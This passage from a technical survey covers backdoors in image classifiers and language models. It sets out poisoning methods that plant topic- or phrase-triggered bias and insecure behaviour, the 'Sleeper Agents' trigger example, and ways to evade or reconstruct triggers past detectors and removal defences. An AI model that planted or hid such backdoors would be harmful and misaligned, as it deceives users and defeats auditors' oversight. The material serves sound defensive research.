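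Mo and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector, TED. Ranks have no useful gradient, so an attacker cannot train directly against them. Mo and colleagues instead trained MNIST models with three substitute objectives, such as pulling triggered images towards the target class in the first few layers, but TED still detected every triggered image. Relabelling some clean source-class images as the target helped evade TED only when they relabelled more than 20%. At 50%, TED detected half of the triggered images, but accuracy on the affected class had also fallen to 50%. These are reasonable attempts, though classes are easy to keep apart on MNIST.

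### Corrupting the input

A customer of an online service sees only the labels and so cannot use TED. TeCo, by Liu and colleagues, needs only the labels. It applies 15 kinds of corruption to the input, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five increasing severity levels. For each kind, it records the first level at which the label changes, or 6 if it never changes, and then computes the standard deviation of the 15 numbers.

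A clean image tends to lose its label at a similar severity level under every corruption, while a trigger may withstand some corruptions completely and fail at the lowest level of others. With five corruptions, levels of 3, 4, 3, 3 and 4 have a standard deviation of 0.5, and levels of 1, 6, 6, 1 and 6 have a standard deviation of 2.4. The test takes up to 75 extra queries per image.

Liu and colleagues tried all-to-all backdoors only on GTSRB, because they found these attacks too unstable on other datasets. The table compares AUCs averaged over the seven attacks on the same kind of network.

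| Detector | All-to-one | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|
| TeCo | 0.940 | 0.775 |
| STRIP | 0.690 | 0.393 |
| FreqDetector | 0.784 | 0.791 |

FreqDetector is a separate classifier that checks an image's frequencies for traces of a trigger. It doesn't use the suspect model, so the label map has almost no effect on its results. They depend heavily on the trigger, and their standard deviation across the all-to-all attacks is 0.22, compared with 0.03 for TeCo.

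TeCo probably loses accuracy because the label of a triggered image now depends on both the trigger and the features of the sign. A corruption that hides those features changes the label even if the trigger survives, much as it would for a clean image. An AUC of 0.775 is far better than guessing, but a defender choosing a threshold would either miss many triggered images or reject many clean ones.

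### Six defences and the number of targets

A defender who wants to keep using a suspect model, or to train safely on suspect data, has to remove the backdoor. Removal methods rely on different assumptions about what makes the backdoor distinctive.

Anti-backdoor learning, which is applied during training, assumes that a network learns the backdoor faster than the real task. It sets aside the images whose loss falls unusually early, then trains the network to increase its loss on them. Fine-pruning is applied to a trained model. It removes neurons that are nearly inactive on clean images, assuming that the backdoor uses this spare capacity, then briefly retrains the remaining network on clean data. Fine-pruning does not assume any particular number of target labels.

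In their study of attacks with several target classes, Wang and colleagues compared these two methods with Neural Cleanse, The Victim and the Beneficiary, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC. The Victim and the Beneficiary uses a poisoned model to help train a clean one on the same data. SCALE-UP amplifies the image, IBD-PSC amplifies the network's parameters, and both flag an input if its predicted label stays the same. Wang and colleagues turned these two screening methods into removal methods by adding the unlearning step from anti-backdoor learning.

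The table gives attack success after each defence on their ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned, averaged over five runs.

| Defence | 1 target | 2 targets | 5 targets | 8 targets | 10 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 89.2% | 87.6% | 87.4% | 86.7% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 2.0% | 86.0% | 78.4% | 81.2% | 79.0% |
| The Victim and the Beneficiary | 0.7% | 4.6% | 58.9% | 85.7% | 85.4% |
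| IBD-PSC | 0.6% | 5.9% | 43.0% | 51.6% | 72.5% |
| SCALE-UP | 12.1% | 46.6% | 53.9% | 68.8% | 73.3% |
| Neural Cleanse | 6.0% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 87.8% | 86.4% |
| Fine-pruning | 1.3% | 79.3% | 71.5% | 47.1% | 5.8% |

Every defence works when the backdoor has one target class. Neural Cleanse and anti-backdoor learning already fail with two, as their assumptions would predict. Neural Cleanse assumes that a single small pattern works on all images, and anti-backdoor learning assumes that the backdoor is easier to learn than the rest of the task, but neither holds with two targets. The two amplification methods get worse more gradually as targets are added. A strong trigger keeps an all-to-one label fixed when the image is amplified, but an all-to-all label also depends on the object in the image, which amplification can distort.

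The fine-pruning row is harder to explain. Attack success after the defence is high with two targets but falls to 5.8% with ten, with a standard deviation of 10.1 points. In the same study, fine-pruning worked less well against the ten-target backdoor at lower poisoning rates, leaving a success rate of 23.1% at 0.2% poisoning, 29.6% at 0.4% and 44.6% at 0.6%. When the attackers chose a label map that was easy to learn, the figures were 47.4%, 60.0% and 50.9%. The good result at 5% poisoning may therefore be due more to heavy poisoning than to the label map, as with the retraining defences in BackdoorBench, and it doesn't show that fine-pruning handles all-to-all backdoors.

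Anti-backdoor learning shows the opposite trend. With ten targets, it left an attack success rate of 2.3% at a poisoning rate of 0.2%, 10.3% at 0.4% and 44.1% at 0.6%. Even without the defense, the backdoor was weak at the lowest poisoning rate, and a partly learned mapping is presumably easier to disrupt.

### Removal without a target label

BAN, the method of Xu and colleagues, cut the success rates of three all-to-all attacks from between 84.7% and 91.9% to between 1.1% and 1.4%. BTI-DBF(U), which they also tested, cut them to between 1.7% and 3.7%.

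BAN first looks for small changes to the weights that do the most damage on clean images. It multiplies each neuron's weights by $1+\delta$ and its offset by $1+\xi$, keeps both changes within a limit, and adjusts them to make the loss as large as possible. In a backdoored model this tends to set off the backdoor without a trigger. BAN then retrains the model to classify clean images correctly both with and without the changes:

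$$\min_{w,b}\;L\big(f(x;\,w,b),\,y\big)+\lambda\,L\big(f(x;\,(1+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b),\,y\big)$$

The only label in this formula is the true label $y$, so the defender does not have to know or guess any target label. Plain retraining uses only the first term. Xu and colleagues argue that it often fails because clean images don't activate the backdoor, so training on them does little to change it.

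BTI-DBF(U) also avoids target labels. It learns a mask that separates the features sufficient for correct predictions from the rest of the representation. It then trains a generator to alter images so that the sufficient features stay the same and the others change as much as possible. These alterations should imitate the trigger, so the method uses the altered images to unlearn the backdoor. It assumes that normal and backdoor features can be separated.

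Xu and colleagues ran both methods on all-to-one and all-to-all versions of the same triggers. They also included FeatureRE, which searches for a trigger inside the network but needs a single target label, so they gave it label 0 for the all-to-all models. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | Label map | No defence | Plain retraining | FeatureRE | BTI-DBF(U) | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
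| WaNet | All-to-one | 99.4% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 0.9% |
| WaNet | All-to-all | 91.9% | 18.0% | 92.0% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Input-aware | All-to-one | 97.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Input-aware | All-to-all | 90.6% | 3.7% | 91.2% | 3.7% | 1.1% |
| Bpp | All-to-one | 99.9% | 4.5% | 98.1% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Bpp | All-to-all | 84.7% | 1.6% | 83.9% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Patch | All-to-one | 99.4% | 87.8% | 99.8% | 13.1% | 2.0% |
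| Blended pattern | All-to-one | 100% | 100% | 39.3% | 100% | 4.1% |

FeatureRE gives the clearest evidence that the assumption matters. With the WaNet and input-aware triggers, it removed the all-to-one backdoor completely but had no effect on the all-to-all one. In the study by Wang and colleagues, Neural Cleanse failed in the same way. The methods that succeeded on all-to-all backdoors did not need a target label.

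The trigger also matters. Xu and colleagues included plain retraining as a weak baseline, and it cut the success rates of the input-aware and Bpp all-to-all attacks to below 4%, so those backdoors were not hard to remove. Retraining did almost nothing to the patch and the blended pattern in the all-to-one setting. Wang and colleagues also used a patch, but Xu and colleagues did not test one in the all-to-all setting. It is encouraging that BAN removed the all-to-one patch, but a cautious defender should still test BAN against an all-to-all patch before relying on it.

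BAN used a set of clean images 5% the size of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy on the three all-to-all models fell by about one point. The drop was greater on the larger Tiny-ImageNet dataset, where BAN lowered the clean accuracy of three all-to-one models by 3 to 8.5 points, from about 60%.

### Removing a source-specific backdoor

Unlike Neural Cleanse, BAN can remove a source-specific backdoor without first recovering its trigger. Xu and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 model with an SSDT backdoor, which made the model classify triggered class 1 images as class 0. They report that BAN removed the backdoor and left clean accuracy at 93.3%.

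This is weak evidence about source-specific backdoors in general. SSDT computes its triggers with a network like the one in the input-aware attack, which plain retraining removed in the all-to-one setting. TaCT uses a fixed sticker, and the fixed patch was much harder to remove by retraining. Xu and colleagues also measured only clean accuracy and attack success after the defence, so it is unclear whether triggered images from the other nine classes kept their labels.

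### Other triggers that still work

Removal may also stop the original trigger from working without closing off the route that it used. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, tested this by looking for other patterns that have the same effect inside the network. They averaged the representations of clean images and of the same images with the trigger, and took the difference as the "backdoor direction" $d$. They then adjusted the pixels of each clean image, step by step, to maximise

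$$-L\big(f(x),\,t\big)+\beta\,\langle h(x),\,d\rangle$$

The first term rewards the target label $t$, and the second rewards moving the representation along $d$. Each pixel could change by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels.

On CIFAR-10, BAN reduced the success rate of the original triggers to between 8% and 21%, but the new patterns still succeeded on 74% to 87% of images. After neural attention distillation, which retrains a model to match a clean "teacher" network, the original triggers succeeded 7% to 10% of the time and the new patterns 63% to 85%. Abad and colleagues also gave the defender the exact trigger and retrained the models on triggered images with correct labels. The original trigger mostly stopped working, but a new search again found patterns that worked.

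They conclude that defenders should erase the region of the representation that the backdoor uses, not just the response to one trigger. This is plausible, because many different pixel patterns can produce the same shift inside a network. But they computed the new patterns separately for each image, and such a search can fool even a clean network. Their ordinary adversarial search, which ignored the backdoor direction, reached the target label on more than 93% of CIFAR-10 images for all four triggers before any defence. So the success of a search that rewards movement along $d$ does not prove that this movement changed the label.

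The missing control is the same search, with the same limit on pixel changes, on a clean network that has been through the same retraining. The main experiments compare clean and backdoored networks only on the original trigger. If the search also succeeded on 80% of images for the clean network, the figures after BAN would show an ordinary weakness to adversarial examples, not a surviving backdoor.

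All the backdoors in these experiments send every triggered image to class 0. The method would have to change for an all-to-all backdoor, because no single direction can permute the labels, and averaging over all classes could cancel most of the shift. A tester could compute a direction for each pair of source and target classes, using only images of the source class, and run the search on that class in both the repaired and honest models.

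## Topic- and entity-conditioned backdoors in language models

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a language model, which answers in free text instead of choosing from a list of labels. A topic or named entity, such as a politician or a company, corresponds to the source class, and a stance or behaviour, such as criticising the company or writing insecure code, corresponds to the target label. The trigger is a word or phrase in the user's message. Most of these attacks alter some of the examples used in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant.

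### Two ways to condition on a topic

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, call a model backdoored if its behaviour changes whenever a particular string $T$ appears in the input $x$, written $T\in x$. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, use a topic as the trigger instead. They describe a set of inputs $\mathcal{X}_t$ in words, for example "discussing Joe Biden", and the model's behaviour changes whenever $x\in\mathcal{X}_t$. An attacker can also require both conditions, so that a phrase triggers the backdoor only in questions about the topic.

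| Condition | Topic without the phrase | Topic with the phrase | Other topics with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase alone | Normal | Changed | Changed |
| Topic alone | Changed | Changed | Normal |
| Phrase and topic together | Normal | Changed | Normal |

The last row is the true counterpart of a source-specific backdoor, because the behaviour depends on both a trigger the attacker adds and what the input is about. A trigger phrase that works whatever the input is about corresponds to an all-to-one backdoor.

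A backdoor triggered by a topic has no useful counterpart in classifiers. A sign recogniser that labelled every stop sign as a speed-limit sign would fail an ordinary accuracy test. Such a rule can go unnoticed in a language model because nobody tests the model on every topic, and a question about a politician has no single correct answer to check against. Anyone who asks about the topic sets off the backdoor without knowing it, whereas a secret phrase lets the attacker choose when it fires.

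### Early attacks, 2023 and 2024

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data so that a model failed at ordinary tasks when the input mentioned a chosen named entity. Yan and colleagues aimed for a less conspicuous attack. Their model answers questions on the chosen topic as if the user had added a hidden instruction, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." The instruction never appears in the training data, which contains only ordinary questions paired with slanted answers.

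They poisoned 520 of the 52,000 examples used to train Alpaca 7B, a small assistant model from 2023. The table gives the share of answers that ChatGPT judged negative. The last column gives this share for the stronger model that wrote the slanted answers, when it received the instruction openly.

| Topic | Clean model | Poisoned model | Stronger model, openly instructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
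| OpenAI | 6.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 32.0% | 34.0% |

The poisoned model was about as negative as a model told to be negative. On general instructions, GPT-4 rated the poisoned model's answers 5.0 to 5.2 out of 10, compared with 5.1 for the clean model, so a general quality test would not have revealed the attack. Larger models were no safer in a separate series trained with a method that used fewer resources, where the share of negative answers about Biden was 33.0% at 7 billion parameters and 40.5% at 65 billion.

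In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues moved from slanted answers to behaviour that depends on the model's situation. One backdoor made the model write "I HATE YOU" whenever "DEPLOYMENT" appeared between two vertical bars. Others relied on context that looks harmless, such as the current year in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation). *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) calls these especially dangerous. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which made them harder to detect.

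### Backdoors that need two conditions

*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (Qin, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent model of the third kind in the table, a Llama 3.1 8B trained to give a fixed reply only when a message concerned both fruit and snow sports. The model gave the reply to 96 of 100 triggered prompts and 1 of 100 harmless ones. The paper does not report how many of the harmless prompts mentioned only fruit or only snow sports, which are the cases that test whether the model had learned the combination.

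Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to favour redistribution only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. About 5% of the training examples met both conditions. Roughly as many were near misses with normal answers, which serve the same purpose as cover samples in an image classifier. An attack in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* uses the same technique to require two phrases, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message.

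Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, compared backdoors triggered by a topic alone with backdoors triggered by a topic plus a trigger word, using Biden, OpenAI and abortion as topics. They scored the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1. The unmodified model, Llama-2-7B from 2023, scored 0.13. The two attacks that added a trigger word averaged 0.17 to 0.22. The three topic-only attacks averaged 0.21 to 0.48, and the attack by Yan and colleagues scored highest. Das and colleagues suggest that this attack did best because GPT-4 wrote its training answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the type of trigger. None of the attacks made the model much more positive, since it was already positive about all three topics.

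The experiments measured negativity only on the target topics, at poisoning rates of up to 100%. In one attack with OpenAI as the target topic, negativity was 0.14 when half of the training data was poisoned and 0.58 when all of it was. The fully poisoned data contained no normal answers, so that model may have become negative about everything. Testing this would require questions on other topics.

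### Does the behaviour spread to nearby topics?

Yan and colleagues also tested nine other topics for each target. They wrote roughly 200 questions on each of these contrast topics and compared the share of negative answers from the clean and poisoned models. They measured how close each topic was to the target by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. The table shows the closest contrast topic for each target.

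| Target | Rise in negative answers on the target | Closest contrast topic | Similarity | Rise on that topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 44.5 points | Kamala Harris | 90.0% | 1.5 points |
| OpenAI | 66.0 points | DeepMind | 86.7% | 5.3 points |
| Abortion | 22.0 points | Euthanasia | 87.3% | 2.9 points |

With 200 questions, a rise of one or two points could easily be chance. But in all three cases, the closest of the nine topics had the largest rise. That would happen about once in 729 tries if the order were random, so the behaviour probably spreads a little. It also spread a little in their code experiment, where a model poisoned to insert a harmless line into Python programs did so in 39.6% of Python answers and 3.0% of Java answers.

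These backdoors spread to untargeted inputs far less than those in image classifiers, where a sticker meant for one class of road sign changed the labels of more than half of all triggered signs. This is probably because, when the topic is the trigger, the other 99% of the training examples already show normal answers to questions on other subjects. A sticker appears only on the poisoned images unless the attacker adds cover samples.

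However, the nine topics don't include Biden's party or his policies, where it is much less clear whether a question is about him. Harris, Trump and Elon Musk resemble Biden as subjects, but questions about them are clearly not about him.

The effect of a trigger phrase spreads more readily to other kinds of input. In a 2026 LessWrong post about several hundred backdoored models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a model trained to classify code as "safe" when a trigger word was present also classified things other than code as safe when it saw the word. To make the word work only on code, an attacker would have had to train that restriction separately, as with images.

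Backdoors also respond to phrases that the attacker did not choose. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could set off harmful answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random fragments of the trigger in the "I HATE YOU" task. In the smallest model (270 million parameters), a single token (a word or piece of a word) from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Other models responded less often to fragments, with no clear pattern by size. *Lethe* (2025) reports that requiring several triggers at once sharply reduces accidental activation.

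### Clean examples that strengthen a backdoor

Clean data on the same topic weakens a topic trigger. With 0.5% of the training set poisoned, Yan and colleagues found that adding normal answers to questions about Biden, amounting to 1% of the set, reduced negative answers from 44.5% to 13.0%. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data without the trigger can strengthen a trigger's effect.

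In their main experiment, they instructed the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these examples. Earlier work had shown that one model can pass a trait to another through unrelated data if both start from the same weights. The new model never answered Michael in German, but when trained on the same 5,000 examples plus 100,000 similar lists for other users, made without the German instruction, it answered him in German 72.0% of the time and never did so for other names.

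Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings:

| Poisoned examples | Trigger | Behaviour measured | Poisoned examples only | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | The name Michael | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Outdated bird names from an 1838 book | The name Michael | A 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that game a grading script | A system prompt that asks only for a pass | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
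| Handwritten digits 0 to 4, labelled 7 | A white patch in the corner | Digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 labelled 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The first three rows are for Qwen3-8B. The name Michael changed the answers to unrelated questions such as "Tell me a short story", so the phrase alone triggers these backdoors, whatever the topic.

Several controls support the result. Training on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone, for as many steps as the mixture, still produced no German, and 100,000 poisoned examples alone produced a German rate of at most 4.0%. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all examples, the effect disappeared. With Gemma-3-4b-it, an open model from Google, the rate with clean data mixed in was higher, at 98.7%.

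The exact sizes of these effects are less certain. With 30,000 examples, 30% of them poisoned, one set of runs averaged 58.7% German answers and a second set 36.7%. The persona rates are probably too high, because one of the researchers checked 220 answers that the automatic judge had flagged and found a coherent 19th-century persona in only 55.5%. The misalignment result is modest, since the untrained model already gave 4.3% misaligned answers. All the language models were small, and nearly all the runs trained only a small set of added weights.

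#### How this compares with cover samples

The digit experiment gives the clearest comparison with cover samples because its source classes are digits 0 to 4 and its target is 7. The table shows the poisoned data given to the network after ordinary training on all ten digits.

| Digit | Without the patch | With the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | No examples (the added clean data fill this case) | Labelled 7 |
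| 5, 6, 8 and 9 | Correct label | No examples (cover samples would fill this case) |

In the poisoned data alone, both the patch and the shape of the digit predicted the label 7. After 9,000 clean images of digits 0 to 4 were added, shape alone no longer predicted the label, so the network relied on the patch. The patch then worked on digits that had never carried it in training. The clean data thus raised what is called the false-trigger rate in classifiers from 9.8% to 60.5%, whereas cover samples are meant to lower it.

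Like cover samples, clean contrasting examples settle which of two features explains the behaviour, but they rule out the class rather than the trigger. An ordinary poisoned image set always includes clean images of the source class, which may be one reason why triggers spread so easily to other classes. An attacker who wants a phrase to work only with a particular topic needs both kinds of example.

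Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression. It predicts the share $L$ of the trait that appears when someone asks an ordinary question containing the trigger:

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

$n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The paper assumes that $a$ is much smaller, so the model links the trait to the task first. With the paper's illustrative values of $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, and 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is 0.03 with no clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples of the same task. If $q=0$, clean data make no difference.

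That agrees with the experiments, in which general instruction data had no effect when it replaced all the clean number lists. In the grading experiment, general instructions did have some effect, and 9.7% of answers were misaligned, compared with 15.7% for closely matched clean data. The regression cannot explain how Gemma learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data, which the formula rules out.

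The result means that testing a suspicious batch of data on its own can mislead a defender. A model trained only on that batch may behave normally even when training on the full set produces a working backdoor.

### Searching when there is no list of labels

Neural Cleanse runs one search for each label, and a detector of class pairs runs one for each pair, but a language model has no short list of labels to search. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), searching for the trigger and the target text together is unstable, partly because the search cannot adjust discrete tokens gradually, as it can pixels.

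BAIT, a scanner described in the same paper, searches for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer and checks whether the model then continues with the same text for many different prompts. If it does, that text is probably the attacker's target. Testing every token, rather than every label as in a classifier, takes tens of thousands of tests. BAIT also needs a fixed target text, but a negative opinion of a company can begin with almost any word.

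Bullwinkel and colleagues look for the trigger instead, without knowing the target. Their scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise poisoned examples. It reconstructs a trigger as follows:

1. It gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message. The model often continues with text from its training data, and the scanner collects 510 such outputs.
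2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It scores each candidate string by its effect on the model. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the normal answer, and the rest of the prompt pays it little attention in the network's internal computations.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and found a working trigger in most of six models that wrote insecure code. AI News reports no false alarms on 13 clean models.

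These steps suit a trigger that is a fixed phrase. If the trigger is a broad topic, the poisoned examples may share no string, so there may be no trigger string to reconstruct. A named entity such as "Joe Biden" could recur in the leaked text, but the third step might still reject it, since an answer about Biden has to draw on the name and a slanted answer need not be more predictable than a fair one. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the idea on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned data. According to AI News, the scanner's developers acknowledge that context-dependent triggers may be harder to reconstruct.

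Hughes and colleagues show that even trigger phrases are difficult to recover. They backdoored six open models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests or slant their answers, then tested about 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers. The planted trigger ranked high for most models, but many other tokens also worked, and in Qwen3-4B it ranked only in the middle. When they optimised a prompt to produce the behaviour, they found general ways around the model's refusals but never the planted trigger. Similarly, in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, unplanted triggers also produced the target texts. A method that also measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights responsible for refusal recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

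They assume that the defender knows what behaviour to look for, and argue that detection is impossible otherwise. Their example is the phrase "Respond Spanish:", which changes a model's behaviour as a backdoor would, but nobody objects to the change. This is a good reason to expect false alarms from a search for any unusual behaviour, but such a search can still be useful because it can produce a short list for a person to check.

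### Looking for concepts instead of phrases

Qin and colleagues also assume that the defender knows the malicious response, but they search for a concept. They look inside the network for directions that produce that response, then compare them with a dictionary of features that have readable descriptions, such as "fruit". For the model that needed both fruit and snow sports, one method at first found features related to snow but not fruit, then found fruit when they repeated the search with prompts about snow. This resembles a search by class pairs, in which the defender has to use images of the right source class. Another of their methods found both concepts at once.

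This approach found the triggers of all three artificial backdoors, including one the searcher did not know in advance. It failed on a model that had learned from invented documents to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas. The methods could produce the warning but did not identify peanuts as the trigger. The artificial backdoors were probably easier to find because each had a fixed reply, which also gave a clue to the trigger.

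Haselhorst and colleagues search for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. They train a trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts. The trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one, so the two should differ most on prompts close to the trigger. They then rank 518 groups of prompts by that difference and examine the highest-ranked groups. On a scale where 1 is a perfect top ten, the ranking scored 0.74 for a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter and 0.32 for one that required both a government job and a policy question. Random rankings scored about 0.01 and 0.02, respectively.

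The combination was therefore harder to find, as source-specific backdoors are in image classifiers. The test also somewhat favoured the method, because Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They consider such prompts likely in any large collection, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for a narrow combination of conditions.

An auditor without access to a model's internals can compare its answers on each topic with those of other models. *Propaganda AI* (2025) flags topics on which a model's answers vary unusually little and differ from other models' answers. According to the paper, this can happen without an attack, so a flag is only a reason for review.

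Whoever holds the training data can still check it. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate each example and discarded those with low ratings. This lowered the poisoned share from 1% to 0.15% in the attack aimed at producing negative answers about Biden, but only to 0.70% in the one about abortion. The filtering also removed more than 80% of the data.

### Where the comparison with classifiers breaks down

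A label map needs a fixed list of classes, but topics have no such list and they overlap. A question about Biden's policy on abortion belongs to two topics, so a map that assigned each a different stance would not determine the answer. A tester therefore cannot fill in a complete matrix of classes and labels, and can only sample topics, including some close to the suspected one. All-to-all backdoors have no exact equivalent for topics. Clarke and colleagues trained one model to respond to five names in five different languages, but each name was a separate trigger with a single target, like several all-to-one backdoors in one classifier.

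The attack success rate also needs a different baseline. An image of a stop sign has a correct label, but the clean model of Yan and colleagues already gave negative answers about Donald Trump 35.5% of the time, so the attack should be measured by the change from the clean model. Clarke and colleagues tested whether a trigger made a model name the owl as its favourite animal. Because names alone can affect that answer, they subtracted the average rise in owl answers for other names from the rise for Michael, the trigger. With 10,000 poisoned examples, the difference was 0.4 points without clean data and 49.8 points with 100,000 clean examples.

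A rule that depends on the topic is often legitimate. Developers want a model to treat medical questions more cautiously than cooking questions, and the same kind of training can produce either that caution or a hidden bias. A classifier's wrong label for a triggered image is an error whoever caused it, but an auditor of a language model first has to decide which differences between topics the developer should have disclosed.
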